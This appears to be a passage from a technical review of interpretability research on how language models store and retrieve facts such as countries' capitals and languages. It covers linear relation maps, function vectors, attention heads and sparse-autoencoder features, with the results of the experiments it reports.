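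*Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, 2026) examines whether a fixed linear formula can turn a word's vector into exactly 1 when a property is true of the thing the word names and exactly 0 when it is false. For GloVe and word2vec, a formula with a cut-off could separate the true cases from the false ones for most properties, but no property allowed an exact readout. Vectors trained for the purpose achieved exact readouts at every size that Quigley's theory permits, so lack of space was not the obstacle. The properties came from general lists of word features, not from geography, but the result is consistent with word vectors separating capitals from other words fairly well without encoding the distinction exactly.

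### How often a fact appears in training

Researchers can test the link to text statistics more directly when a language model's training text is public. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used three such models: OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, which has six billion weights. For about two dozen relations, including capitals, currencies and company headquarters, they counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same stretch of training text. For OLMo, they searched about two trillion tokens.

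For each relation, they then fitted a linear map from the model's hidden state at the subject to the hidden state that produces the answer. To score the map, they used it to edit the hidden state at one subject and checked whether the model gave another subject's answer. They call the share of successful edits causality, and they counted a relation as almost perfectly linear when its causality exceeded 0.9.

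Causality correlated strongly with how often subject and answer appeared together (r = 0.82), and less strongly with how often the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) appeared at all. Average causality passed 0.9 once a relation's pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Whether OLMo reached its threshold early or late in training made no difference. Some relations were linear below the threshold, so reaching it is usually sufficient but not necessary.

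A model can also answer well without a good linear map. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

If frequency leaves such a clear trace in a model, it should be possible to estimate from the model how often a word appeared in its training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate how often an answer had appeared, using measurements of the linear map, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten. A regression fitted on OLMo got 65% right for GPT-J, whose training text was not used in the fitting, compared with 42% when it used GPT-J's accuracy and confidence instead, and 31% for always guessing the average. The gain was smaller when the regression was fitted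 on GPT-J and tested on OLMo (49%, against 41% for each of the other two methods). For Brazil's language, the regression estimated that "Portuguese" appeared 845,406 times, and the true count was 561,005. But its estimate for "Princess Diana" was about 4.6 times too low when the subject was Prince William and 207 times too low when it was Prince Harry.

These results may be compatible with the finding that word-vector analogies survive when their own pairs are removed, despite the apparent conflict, because a parallelogram among word vectors is different from a map that steers a model's answers. Facts that people state often may also have subjects and answers that appear in plenty of other informative text, and a correlation can't separate the two effects. Training a language model on text in which France and Paris never appear together would settle the question. Merullo and colleagues note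 that retraining models to test causes was too expensive, and they make no causal claim.

### Teaching a model invented capitals

Invented countries avoid part of this problem because the researcher controls everything the model reads about them. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 countries, each with a capital known for an animal. Copperton, for example, is the capital of Andoria and known for its lion. They fine-tuned existing models (continued their training) on one of two sets of texts. The Narrative texts stated each fact outright in ten different wordings. The Referencing texts gave it only indirectly, for instance by assigning the colours red, green and blue to three cities and saying that the country's capital is the green one. In these texts, the wrong cities appeared next to the country as often as the right one.

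Models trained on the Narrative texts were much more likely to produce the right city than a wrong one. But they were almost as likely to produce the right city after "the capital city of Andoria is not" as after "the capital city of Andoria is". They had learned to associate the words, largely regardless of what the sentence claimed. Models trained on the Referencing texts did distinguish the two phrases.

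Meta's LLaMA 3 8B answered every direct question correctly after training on either the Narrative or the Referencing texts. When it had to combine two facts, as in "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?", it scored 38.8% after the Narrative texts and 92.5% after the Referencing texts. On reversed questions, such as which city is famous for its lion, it scored 52.5% and 97.5%. The gap on two-fact questions was no smaller for the much larger LLaMA 3 70B, which scored 35.0% and 91.2%.

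Zhang and colleagues then reset the fine-tuned weights to their old values, a few layers at a time. After Narrative training, direct answers depended mostly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After Referencing training, both depended on the lowest third. They conclude that models store co-occurrence and factual association separately. These results support some separation, but the Referencing texts also gave the models practice at choosing among candidates and following a link through an intermediate step. The harder questions require much the same skills, so part of the improvement may come from practicing that kind of question rather than from storing the fact in a better way.

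Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these two things. They used 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals and, for most tests, Pythia-410M, a very small open model. In the first stage, one copy of the model trained on 1,000 pairs written only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), while another trained on the same pairs in five forms, including a question and a short dialogue. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on the other 1,000 pairs, all written as statements. Any difference between the copies on the second set of capitals must therefore come from the first stage.

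The table gives the share of correct answers on 300 of the new pairs, averaged over eight training runs.

| Prompt for the new capitals | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| Capital of X: (as a list item) | 0.0% | 97.7% |

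So a model can complete "the capital of X is" almost perfectly but fail every time the same request appears as a list item. Quadrupling the second-stage training left the list score at zero. Earlier practice helped even when its content was useless. A model that had practised on wrong capitals averaged 68% on the last two prompts in the table, and one that had practised on currencies averaged 94%. But practice did little for "X's capital is", which shares no two-word sequence with the forms used in stage one.

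The failures depended on the hidden state at the last token before the answer. When Jang and colleagues replaced that state in the list prompt with the one from the statement prompt, the score rose from 0% to 96.3%, while replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. Adding one fixed direction to the last-token state raised the score to 92.1%, and a direction derived from facts about birth years raised it to 91.0%. The direction therefore cannot be supplying the capital. It seems to put the model into a condition in which it outputs the stored answer.

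The researchers produced the same change during training. They trained a model on the ordinary statements while shifting this hidden state towards that of another prompt form, then removed the shift before testing. The model's accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training.

Pythia-410M is tiny, and a few thousand fine-tuning sentences poorly represent the many ways web pages mention that Paris is the capital of France. Large models probably have no such trouble with France. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a correct completion of a familiar sentence will carry over to other uses of the fact, or that a failure on an unfamiliar wording means the fact is missing.

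## Turning a country into its capital or language with one operation

The direction that helped Jang and colleagues' model give its stored capitals wasn't specific to capitals, since one derived from birth years worked almost as well. Other researchers have looked for operations that belong to a single relation, such as one that turns any country into its capital and another that turns it into its language.

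### One matrix for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace most of the model's work on such a question with one formula:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the hidden state at the last token of the country's name, taken from an intermediate layer of the model. The answer state o is the final hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, which must work for every country. The fixed offset of word-vector arithmetic is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged, so the operation only adds b to s.

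Hernandez and colleagues didn't train W on correct answers, as one would train a probe. They calculated it from the model's own derivatives. Suppose someone nudges one number in the hidden state at "France" and records how much each number in o moves. Repeating this for every number in s fills a table, called the Jacobian, which describes how the model responds to tiny changes around France. If F(s) is the answer state that the model computes from s, and J is the Jacobian at France, then for nearby states

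F(s) ≈ F(France) + J (s − France)

which has the required form, with W = J and b = F(France) − J · France. The researchers averaged W and b over eight subjects, each time placing the other seven in the prompt as worked examples, and then applied the formula to new subjects.

For capitals, the answer state changed about four times as much between two countries as the averaged W predicted, so the researchers multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for all relations in GPT-J. They attribute the mismatch partly to layer normalisation, a step that rescales hidden states inside the model. Whatever the cause, the slope near one country differs from the slope between countries, so the formula can only be an approximation.

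### Sending Germany and Austria to the same language

An exact fixed offset can't give Germany and Austria the same language unless the two countries have the same vector. A matrix doesn't have this problem, because it can discard information. The formula gives the same result for both countries whenever

W (Germany − Austria) = 0

which means only that W ignores the ways in which the two countries differ. Take invented hidden states of three numbers, where the first stands for speaking German, the second for speaking French, and the third for everything else about the country:

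Germany = (4, 0, 3)
Austria = (4, 0, −2)
France = (0, 4, 1)

A language matrix that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third maps Germany and Austria to (4, 0) and France to (0, 4). A capital matrix can use the third number, which separates Berlin from Vienna. Different matrices can therefore extract the capital and the language from the same hidden state.

### Two tests of the maps

Hernandez and colleagues scored each map in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model give the same top word. *Causality*, the score that later work compared with training frequency, is the share of successful edits. To make GPT-J treat one subject as if it had another subject's answer, they changed the hidden state by

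Δs = W† (o′ − o)

where o is the present answer state, o′ is the one they wanted, and W† is an approximate inverse of W. An edit succeeded if the new answer became the model's top prediction. An exact inverse would have amplified the noise in W's weakest directions, so they used only its strongest ones, 68 for capitals and 63 for languages.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-J. All scores cover only subjects for which the model itself answered correctly.

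| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Country to language | 14 | 88% | 99% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Food to country | 26 | 51% | 97% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
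| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Here the map works as well for languages as for capitals, unlike in the word-vector tests. The data contain 24 countries but only 14 languages, so the map had to send several countries to the same language. Fewer possible answers also make a lucky guess more likely, but the maps beat random guessing on nearly every relation. A fixed offset estimated from the same examples did worse than the matrix.

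These tests are small. The researchers built each map from eight countries and scored it on the remaining 16 or so, which means 88% is roughly 14 out of 16, averaged over 24 trials. They also picked the layer and the number of directions that gave each relation its best causality score, which probably inflates the scores in the last column somewhat.

About half of the 47 relations had a faithfulness above 60%. None of the linear methods exceeded 6% for chief executives, although GPT-J could name dozens of them. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the answers in the worst relations tend to be names of people or companies, and suggested that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer. Rarity in the training text may also contribute, since Merullo and colleagues later found a link between frequency and linearity.

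Currency is unusual because the edits almost always worked, even though the map predicted the right answer only 58% of the time. For a faithful prediction, W s + b has to be close enough to the right currency to beat every other word in the vocabulary. An edit only has to push the country's hidden state in roughly the right direction, and the model's later layers then produce the answer.

### What a good map shows

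A faithfulness of 88% means that one matrix can usually compute the capital from the country's hidden state, but it doesn't establish that GPT-J computes it that way. For capitals, the researchers took s at layer 3 of 28. After that layer, the model moves information from the country's name to the last word of the prompt and passes it through many nonlinear steps before producing the answer. W summarises the combined effect of these operations, and models that work quite differently inside could have much the same W.

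The edits are stronger evidence because they change the model's output, which shows that the directions W picks out at the country's name influence the capital GPT-J gives. They worked about as well as replacing the subject's hidden state with the other subject's. Inserting a vector for the answer at the same place was less effective, so the edit does more than write "Beijing" into the model.

However, the edits don't show whether capitals and languages depend on one shared representation of France. In the invented example, the smallest change that turns France's language into German is (4, −4, 0), which produces the state (4, 0, 1). This state has Germany's language but keeps France's third number, so a model with it might give German as the language of France and still give Paris as the capital. Hernandez and colleagues scored each edit only on the relation whose map they had used, so the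 edits could have changed the whole country or only one fact about it.

They also used the maps to read a hidden state when the model was about to give a wrong answer. Their prompts covered many relations besides capitals. Each prompt stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence again. GPT-J nearly always repeated the falsehood. When applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the maps ranked the true answer first in 54% of 11,891 prompts, compared with 2% for the model's own output. So the subject's hidden state can still contain a fact when the model's answer contradicts it.

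*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) returned to linear maps with more examples of each relation. The researchers trained linear probes on 80% of the subjects to predict the answer word's row in the unembedding matrix, then tested them on the rest. Hernandez and colleagues had reported that they could not recover this row linearly. The new probes recovered it, but the signal was considerably weaker in the initial word vectors than in the middle and late layers. This suggests that the early layers add much of the information about a country to the hidden state at its name.

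Training a map on correct answers brings back the risk of memorisation, though. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) points out that each of its relations had fewer training pairs than a hidden state has numbers. Many different matrices then fit the training pairs perfectly, including some that do not generalise. The study therefore scores its maps only on subjects left out of the fitting. The score measures how much closer the mapped hidden state is to the answer's hidden state than the subject's original hidden state was.

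### A vector that turns Poland into Warsaw

A model might also apply a relation by adding a vector as it runs. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found such a vector for capitals in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. In one prompt, they gave Somalia and its capital, Mogadishu, as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. When they applied the logit lens to the last token after every layer, the top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The switch came when the feed-forward part of layer 19 added its output, so they saved that output as a "get capital" vector.

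To test whether the vector would work in other prompts, the researchers wrote nonsense prompts that repeated a few random words and a country, such as "table mug free China", and stopped just before the country would appear again. Nothing in these prompts suggests capitals. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, GPT-2 Medium's top prediction changed from "China" to "Beijing".

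A little algebra shows how a vector taken from a question about Poland can produce Beijing. Write x for the hidden state, g for the added vector and u for a word's row in the unembedding matrix. Ignoring the final rescaling, the word's score is

u · (x + g) = u · x + u · g

The second term is the same for every country, so the vector raises Beijing's score just as much after "Poland" as after "China". Only the first term can favor Beijing after "China" and Warsaw after "Poland". The vector seems to signal that the answer should be a capital, while the hidden state (or the attention heads in the remaining layers) determines which one.

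Across the countries and territories tested, the vector raised the right capital's average rank from about tenth to third, and put it first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases it had no real effect, and sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium only weakly associated some less frequently mentioned countries with their capitals. On direct questions without a worked example, the vector raised accuracy from 5.6% to 33.0%. Part of that gain comes from format, since without the vector the model tends to start a full sentence instead of giving just the city.

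The model seems to use this mechanism to recall facts from training. When the prompt had already stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the stage when "Poland" was the top word disappeared, and "Warsaw" was the top word from layer 16. Removing the later feed-forward parts also did much less damage when the answer was in the prompt, which fits the idea that attention heads can copy it from there.

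The pattern of a country followed by its capital also appeared in most of the other models tested, the largest of which was BLOOM, with 176 billion weights. The vector was harder to reproduce. In GPT-J, the same procedure had only a weak effect on capitals, although it worked well for changing words to upper case. Merullo and colleagues had to choose the layers by hand and could not tell whether GPT-J lacks the mechanism or needs different settings.

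The researchers did not find the pattern at all for languages. GPT-2 Medium answered 71.2% of questions about countries' official languages correctly, but the country hardly rose in the rankings before the language appeared. The researchers connect this with the failure of word-vector arithmetic on relations that aren't one-to-one. But the algebra above doesn't require such a failure, because an added vector can raise the score of "German" enough for it to rank first for both Germany and Austria. Noun plurals, which are one-to-one, also mostly lacked the pattern, so shared answers may not be the whole explanation. Still, the result suggests that GPT-2 Medium handles capitals and languages differently at the last token.

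### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for relations in the outputs of attention heads. If a prompt lists Italy and Rome, then Japan and Tokyo, and ends with France, the model has to infer the relation from the pairs because the word "capital" never appears. Attention heads then have to carry the relation to the last token.

For each relation, the researchers ran 100 prompts with ten pairs each and averaged the output of every head at the last token. Since the countries differ from prompt to prompt, the average should mostly retain what the prompts share. To find out which heads matter, they shuffled the answers in other prompts so that the pairs no longer showed any relation. They then inserted one head's average output and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They averaged this effect over 18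 tasks and kept the ten strongest of GPT-J's 448 heads. The function vector for a relation is the sum of those ten heads' averages:

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

The same ten heads serve every relation, and only their average outputs differ.

Adding v to the hidden state at the last token in layer 9 made GPT-J apply the relation in new text. After "When you think of Netherlands," the unaltered model continued with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the vector for capitals added, it continued with Amsterdam. Across many countries, the share of continuations that named the capital within ten tokens rose from 7.4% to 72.4%. When the prompt contained only a country in a question-and-answer format, the share was 83.2%. These figures exclude countries whose capital GPT-J couldn't give after ten examples. Amsterdam is also the best-known Dutch city, so that example alone doesn't show whether the model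 applied "capital of" or "most famous city in".

Todd and colleagues also applied the unembedding matrix directly to the vector for capitals. The highest-scoring words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. The vector therefore raises the scores of capitals in general, and it raises the score of Paris by the same amount whether the country is France or the Netherlands.

This push doesn't fully explain the vector's effect. The researchers built other vectors that favoured the same words by nearly the same amounts. One that matched the top 100 words scored 58.1% on capitals, and one that matched the whole vocabulary scored 29.0%, though both figures varied a good deal between runs. Function vectors also worked best when added to the early and middle layers and did almost nothing in late ones, whereas the vector from GPT-2 Medium worked late. Function vectors therefore seem to set off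 a computation in the layers that follow, since a vector that merely raised the scores of capital cities should still work near the end.

The vector for currencies decodes to Japanese, Chinese, Arabic, Russian and American. None of these is a currency, but they may appear because a currency's name often follows a nationality, as in "Japanese yen". The decoded words are thus a poor guide to what a vector does. The tasks did not include naming a country's language, so these experiments provide no evidence about how models link France to French.

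Function vectors can sometimes form a parallelogram of their own. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to copy the last (France), and a third is to give the capital of the first (Rome). Todd and colleagues computed

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

and used the result to ask for the capital of the last country, which is Paris. In GPT-J this combined vector was right 60% of the time, against 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of the task and 32% for the unaltered model after ten examples. In the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 the combined vector did worse than the direct one (37% against 73%), and in the 70-billion version it did slightly better (94% against 91%). This suggests that "which country" and "what to say about it" can be partly separate instructions, but not that they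 combine reliably.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors on newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. He built them from differences between average hidden states instead of sums over selected heads. The vectors often worked even where the logit lens could not find the right answer in the middle of the model, although he had expected them to fail there. The reverse, where the lens found the answer but steering did not work, occurred in only three of 72 combinations of task and model.

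By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that the logit lens predicts well which concepts a researcher can steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Both results can be right, because the two studies tested different kinds of vector and a measure can rank concepts correctly while missing much of the information in each case. Nadaf's result is also a reason for caution about languages in GPT-2 Medium. The evidence for a different mechanism there was that the logit lens did not show the country, but the country could have been present in a form the lens doesn't pick up.

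### Heads that decode to the name of the task

A function vector is extracted from worked examples, but people usually ask for the capital of France without giving any. Later work found that vectors extracted from instructions rely on a mostly different set of attention heads. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for something that instructions and examples have in common, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

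Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of individual attention heads. For "The capital city of Japan is", the output of one head in layer 16 decoded to "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for city. It also decoded to "cities" for a prompt that never used the word "city" and only listed England with London and Korea with Seoul before ending in Japan. For a question about which company makes a product, the same head's output decoded to "companies". Yang and colleagues call such heads lexical task heads because their output resembles a word for the task rather than the answer.

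On average over 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. The definition of a lexical head is lenient, since a head qualifies if just one of its ten top words is on a list of terms for the task in at least 10% of the prompts of one style. Yang and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were to these thresholds and admit that the word lists involve judgement.

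The researchers also tested whether the heads affect the model's answers, which overlap alone would not show. They averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts about capitals, scaled up the averages, and inserted them into a prompt that contained only a country, such as "Japan:". The model then gave the capital more often. Outputs from instruction prompts worked about as well as outputs from example prompts. Averaging makes it unlikely that the heads were just supplying a particular answer.

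Outputs of the same heads from prompts such as "The currency used in Japan is" served as a control. They did not have the same effect on capitals, so the signal is specific to the relation.

The outputs of another set of heads, which the researchers call retrieval heads, decode to the answer itself. Earlier research had found that such heads extract a range of things connected with Japan, such as "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". When Yang and colleagues strengthened the lexical task heads, more of the retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and they favoured it more strongly. On this account, the relation selects among candidates supplied by the country. This is close to using one representation of France to answer several questions, although the experiment changed the relation while keeping the country fixed. A direct test would change the country and keep the relation fixed.

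The strength of the task signal also helps explain why wording matters. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the lexical heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to errors. Boosting the heads corrected some of the errors. One ambiguous prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a Dodge car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with a misleading pair, like Hwasong-6 and North Korea, activated the heads for "country" more strongly and the heads for "company" less.

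The heads explain only part of the behaviour, since inserting their outputs recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. For two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country a national park is in, Yang and colleagues found separate heads for "country" and "capital city". Activating both sets recovered 12% to 50% of performance across the two-step tasks they tried. The method finds only heads whose output resembles a word, so a model may also represent "capital of" in places the logit lens can't decode.

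## Sparse features for a country, its capital and its language

To find a function vector or a lexical task head, a researcher has to choose a relation first and then look for what carries it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require that choice, because it learns its features from ordinary text and researchers work out afterwards what each one relates to. If one feature for France helps produce the capital, the currency and the language, the model probably draws on a shared representation of the country.

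### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models and published them. Each one turns a hidden state h into a list of feature activations f, and then turns f back into an approximation ĥ of the hidden state:

f = σ(E h + b)
ĥ = D f + c

The encoder matrix E computes one number for every feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature. The decoder matrix D has one column per feature, and this column is the feature's direction. So ĥ is a sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant c. Training minimises

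|h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and λ is the penalty for each additional active feature, so activating a feature is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than λ. Lieberum and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on hidden states from four billion tokens of text.

This formula doesn't take meaning into account, and the penalty λ can produce odd results for countries. Suppose a model has one direction for France and another for the French language, and the two nearly always occur together. An SAE can cover both with one feature pointing somewhere between them, which incurs the penalty λ once instead of twice. A larger dictionary may have room for a separate Paris feature, which incurs a penalty of λ, whereas combining "France" and "capital city" would incur 2λ. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating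 Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, describe the general problem as feature splitting, in which several specialised features replace one general feature as dictionaries grow.

Specialised features can also keep general ones from activating. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) mentions earlier work in which a feature for the token "lion" could stop a feature for words beginning with L from activating on that token. Similarly, a Paris feature could keep a France feature inactive at "Paris", even if the hidden state contains information about both. The paper also reports that SAEs trained on the same data learn somewhat different dictionaries, so a France feature depends partly on the model and partly on the particular SAE.

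The reconstruction isn't perfect either. Lieberum and colleagues replaced hidden states with their SAEs' reconstructions and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. Predictions worsened more when they replaced the residual stream than when they replaced attention or feed-forward outputs, probably because every later layer depends on the residual stream. They add that researchers don't agree on how to measure an SAE's quality.

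### Features about France in four models

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page for each feature in many published dictionaries. Most pages describe the feature with a label and a list of words it promotes. A language model writes the label after reading texts on which the feature is strongly active. The site makes the list by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction.

| Model | Where in the model | Promoted words | Automatic label |
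|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | input to the first layer | French, Frenchman, France, Belgian, Dutch, Spanish, Italian | French-related entities or topics |
| Llama 3.1 8B | layer 8 | France, Paris, Renault, French | French entities and culture |
| Gemma 2 2B | layer 21 | French, France, Paris, 法国 (Chinese for France) | geographical locations and administrative divisions |
| Gemma 3 27B | layer 31 | France, French, フランス (Japanese for France), Parisian, 法國 | France, Paris, French things |

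Each unit of activation of the Gemma 2 2B feature adds 1.13 to the scores of both "French" and "France" and 0.97 to the score of "Paris". If this feature were active at the end of "the capital of France is", it would raise "French" slightly more than "Paris", so the model would need something else to select the city. That fits the account by Yang and colleagues, in which the country supplies candidates and the relation selects among them.

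The words whose scores the same feature lowers most include the French words "nôtre", "étoient" and "enfans", the last two in old spellings. So the feature doesn't seem to push the model towards writing in French generally.

The GPT-2 small feature is harder to interpret. At the input to the first layer, a hidden state encodes only the token and its position, so no feature there can respond to the topic of a passage. Neuronpedia's second label for this feature, "occurrences of the word 'French'", is closer to what such a feature could detect. The words it promotes probably mean little too, because twelve layers still process the hidden state before GPT-2 small scores any words. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the output, so the list may show little more than which words have vectors similar to the one for "French", which would explain why it includes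 Belgian, Dutch and Spanish.

The features in the table seem to range from one for a word among other nationality words to one for a concept of France that spans several languages. Neuronpedia's list for Gemma 3 27B also includes Korean, Arabic and Russian words for France, while its list for Llama 3.1 8B includes a French carmaker. These four features can't establish a trend across layers, because they come from four models that differ in size and training text, and the dictionaries range from 24,576 features to about 262,000. To show a trend, a researcher would have to collect every feature connected with France at every layer of one model, using dictionaries of the same size.

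Even then, labels and promoted words would be weak evidence. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of description on thousands of features in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One feature is most active on sentences about business competition, but it promotes words about war. A reader couldn't tell from either description alone that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

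In one test, the researchers amplified a feature while the model generated text, then did the same with two random features. A second model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched a description of the first feature. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2, it picked correctly 49.2% of the time when the description came from texts that activate the feature and 56.5% when it came from words the feature promotes, compared with 33% for guessing. Descriptions from activating texts were usually better at predicting which inputs activate a feature. Descriptions from promoted words did worse in early layers, so the lists of promoted words might look tidier in later layers even if the model represented France equally well throughout.

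Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both kinds of test. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear connection for 13. For the other 46, they covered different aspects of the feature or differed in how general they were. The label and promoted words of the Gemma 2 2B feature in the table disagree, since the label is about places in general but the words are about France. Finding out what the feature does requires changing it and observing the model's answers.

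### From single features to a China component

Deng and colleagues studied groups of features in Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries. They asked the model for the capital, currency and main language of ten countries (China, France, Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Poland, Russia, Spain, the UK and the US). In every prompt, they put three worked examples, about Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, before the question.

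At each layer, the researchers kept the features that were among the five most active at any token of the prompt. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped as too general any features that were active on more than 1% of the tokens in ordinary text. A *component* is a set of features that remain linked, directly or through other features.

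A link between two features means only that they are active on the same tokens. Over five tokens, the activations (0, 0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2, 0) have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever the two features represent. If the fourth token is "China", features for China, for Asia and for large countries could all end up in one component. A link also doesn't show that one feature causes the other to activate.

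Usually only two or three components from a prompt had a large effect on the answer. Deng and colleagues first tried to identify them by their Neuronpedia labels, but none of the components from the prompts about Spain had a label mentioning Spain. They therefore removed each component in turn and selected the ones whose removal changed the answers most systematically.

The main China component was identical in the capital and currency prompts. The model could have processed "China" differently in each, because the relation comes before the country, as in "The capital city of China is". The components for "language" from prompts about China and Nigeria were also nearly identical. For the experiments, the researchers kept only the part of each country's component that all three relations shared, and only the part of each relation's component that all ten countries shared.

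### Removing the country or the relation

The table shows the most likely next words and their probabilities before and after Deng and colleagues set a component's features to zero.

| Question | Unaltered model | Without the country | Without the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% | the 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4%, Shanghai 5.0% |
| Capital of Nigeria | Abuja 85%, Lagos 11% | New 7.7%, Islamabad 7.3%, Kathmandu 6.0% | Lagos 17%, the 12%, Nigeria 7.1%, Abuja 3.4% |
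| Currency of China | Yuan 80% | Euro 64%, Lira 20% | Yuan 59% |
| Language of China | Mandarin 59%, Chinese 37% | Spanish 49%, English 22% | Chinese 24%, China 18%, Mandarin 11% |
| Language of Nigeria | English 72% | English 50%, French 31% | Nigeria 40%, English 14% |

Without the China component, the model still gives a capital, a currency or a language, but that of another country. If the relation component is removed instead, the model mostly gives words connected with China. The exception is currency, where "Yuan" remains by far the most likely answer, so the currency component can't be the only thing that leads the model to name a currency.

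Without the capital component, Lagos becomes five times as likely as Abuja, and Shanghai becomes almost as likely as Beijing. The component seems to help distinguish a capital from a country's other large cities.

The edits probably don't damage the model in general. At each layer, they replaced the hidden state with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, so they changed more than the intended features. But removing most other components had little effect on the answer, which would be surprising if reconstruction errors were causing such damage.

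Deng and colleagues also checked whether removing components spoils other answers. After they removed country and relation components, the model still correctly answered nearly all questions about other combinations of country and relation, and every question about verbs, such as naming a past tense. Its accuracy at translating English words into Spanish, French and German fell to 93%. The researchers suggest that some information about countries and languages overlaps, which is plausible because France, Germany and Spain were among the ten countries.

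### Changing the country, the relation or both

To steer the model, the researchers removed the component for the country in the prompt and amplified the component for another country. They did the same with relations, and then with both at once. They used direct questions without worked examples, so the components had to work in a new format. An edit counted as successful if the model's next five tokens contained a correct answer for the new country or relation.

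| What the edit changed | Capital | Currency | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | .98 | .93 | .96 |
| Relation only | 1.0 | .85 | .95 |
| Country and relation | 1.0 | .77 | .93 |

The columns show which relation the model should answer about after the edit. When the researchers changed China to Nigeria, the model's top answer became Abuja for the capital (87%), naira for the currency (75%) and English for the language (71%). Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, also spoken in Nigeria, were among the next candidates for the language, so the edit did more than insert one word. France was one of the easiest countries to steer to, and edits to France succeeded in all 27 prompts about other countries.

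Some switches would have succeeded anyway, because France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and the researchers accepted English for Nigeria, the UK and the US. This affects only six of the 90 possible switches for currency and six for language, too few to matter much. A bigger concern is that removing the China component already made "Euro" the most likely currency, so a switch from China to France might succeed on currency even if the France component had no effect.

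The scoring was also lenient. When the researchers changed a question about China's language into one about Nigeria's capital, the most likely next word was "Lagos" (73%), ahead of "Abuja" (23%). The full answer named both cities and apparently counted as a success, since the reported success rate for Nigeria's capital is 100%.

Most failures on country questions were partial, typically with the model answering the right relation for the wrong country, often the one named in the prompt. When both the country and the relation were changed, the method was weakest on currencies, with only 22% success for Japan and 50% for Poland and Russia. It also worked less well outside geography. For verbs, changing the relation succeeded in only 23% of cases, and the model sometimes produced nonsense.

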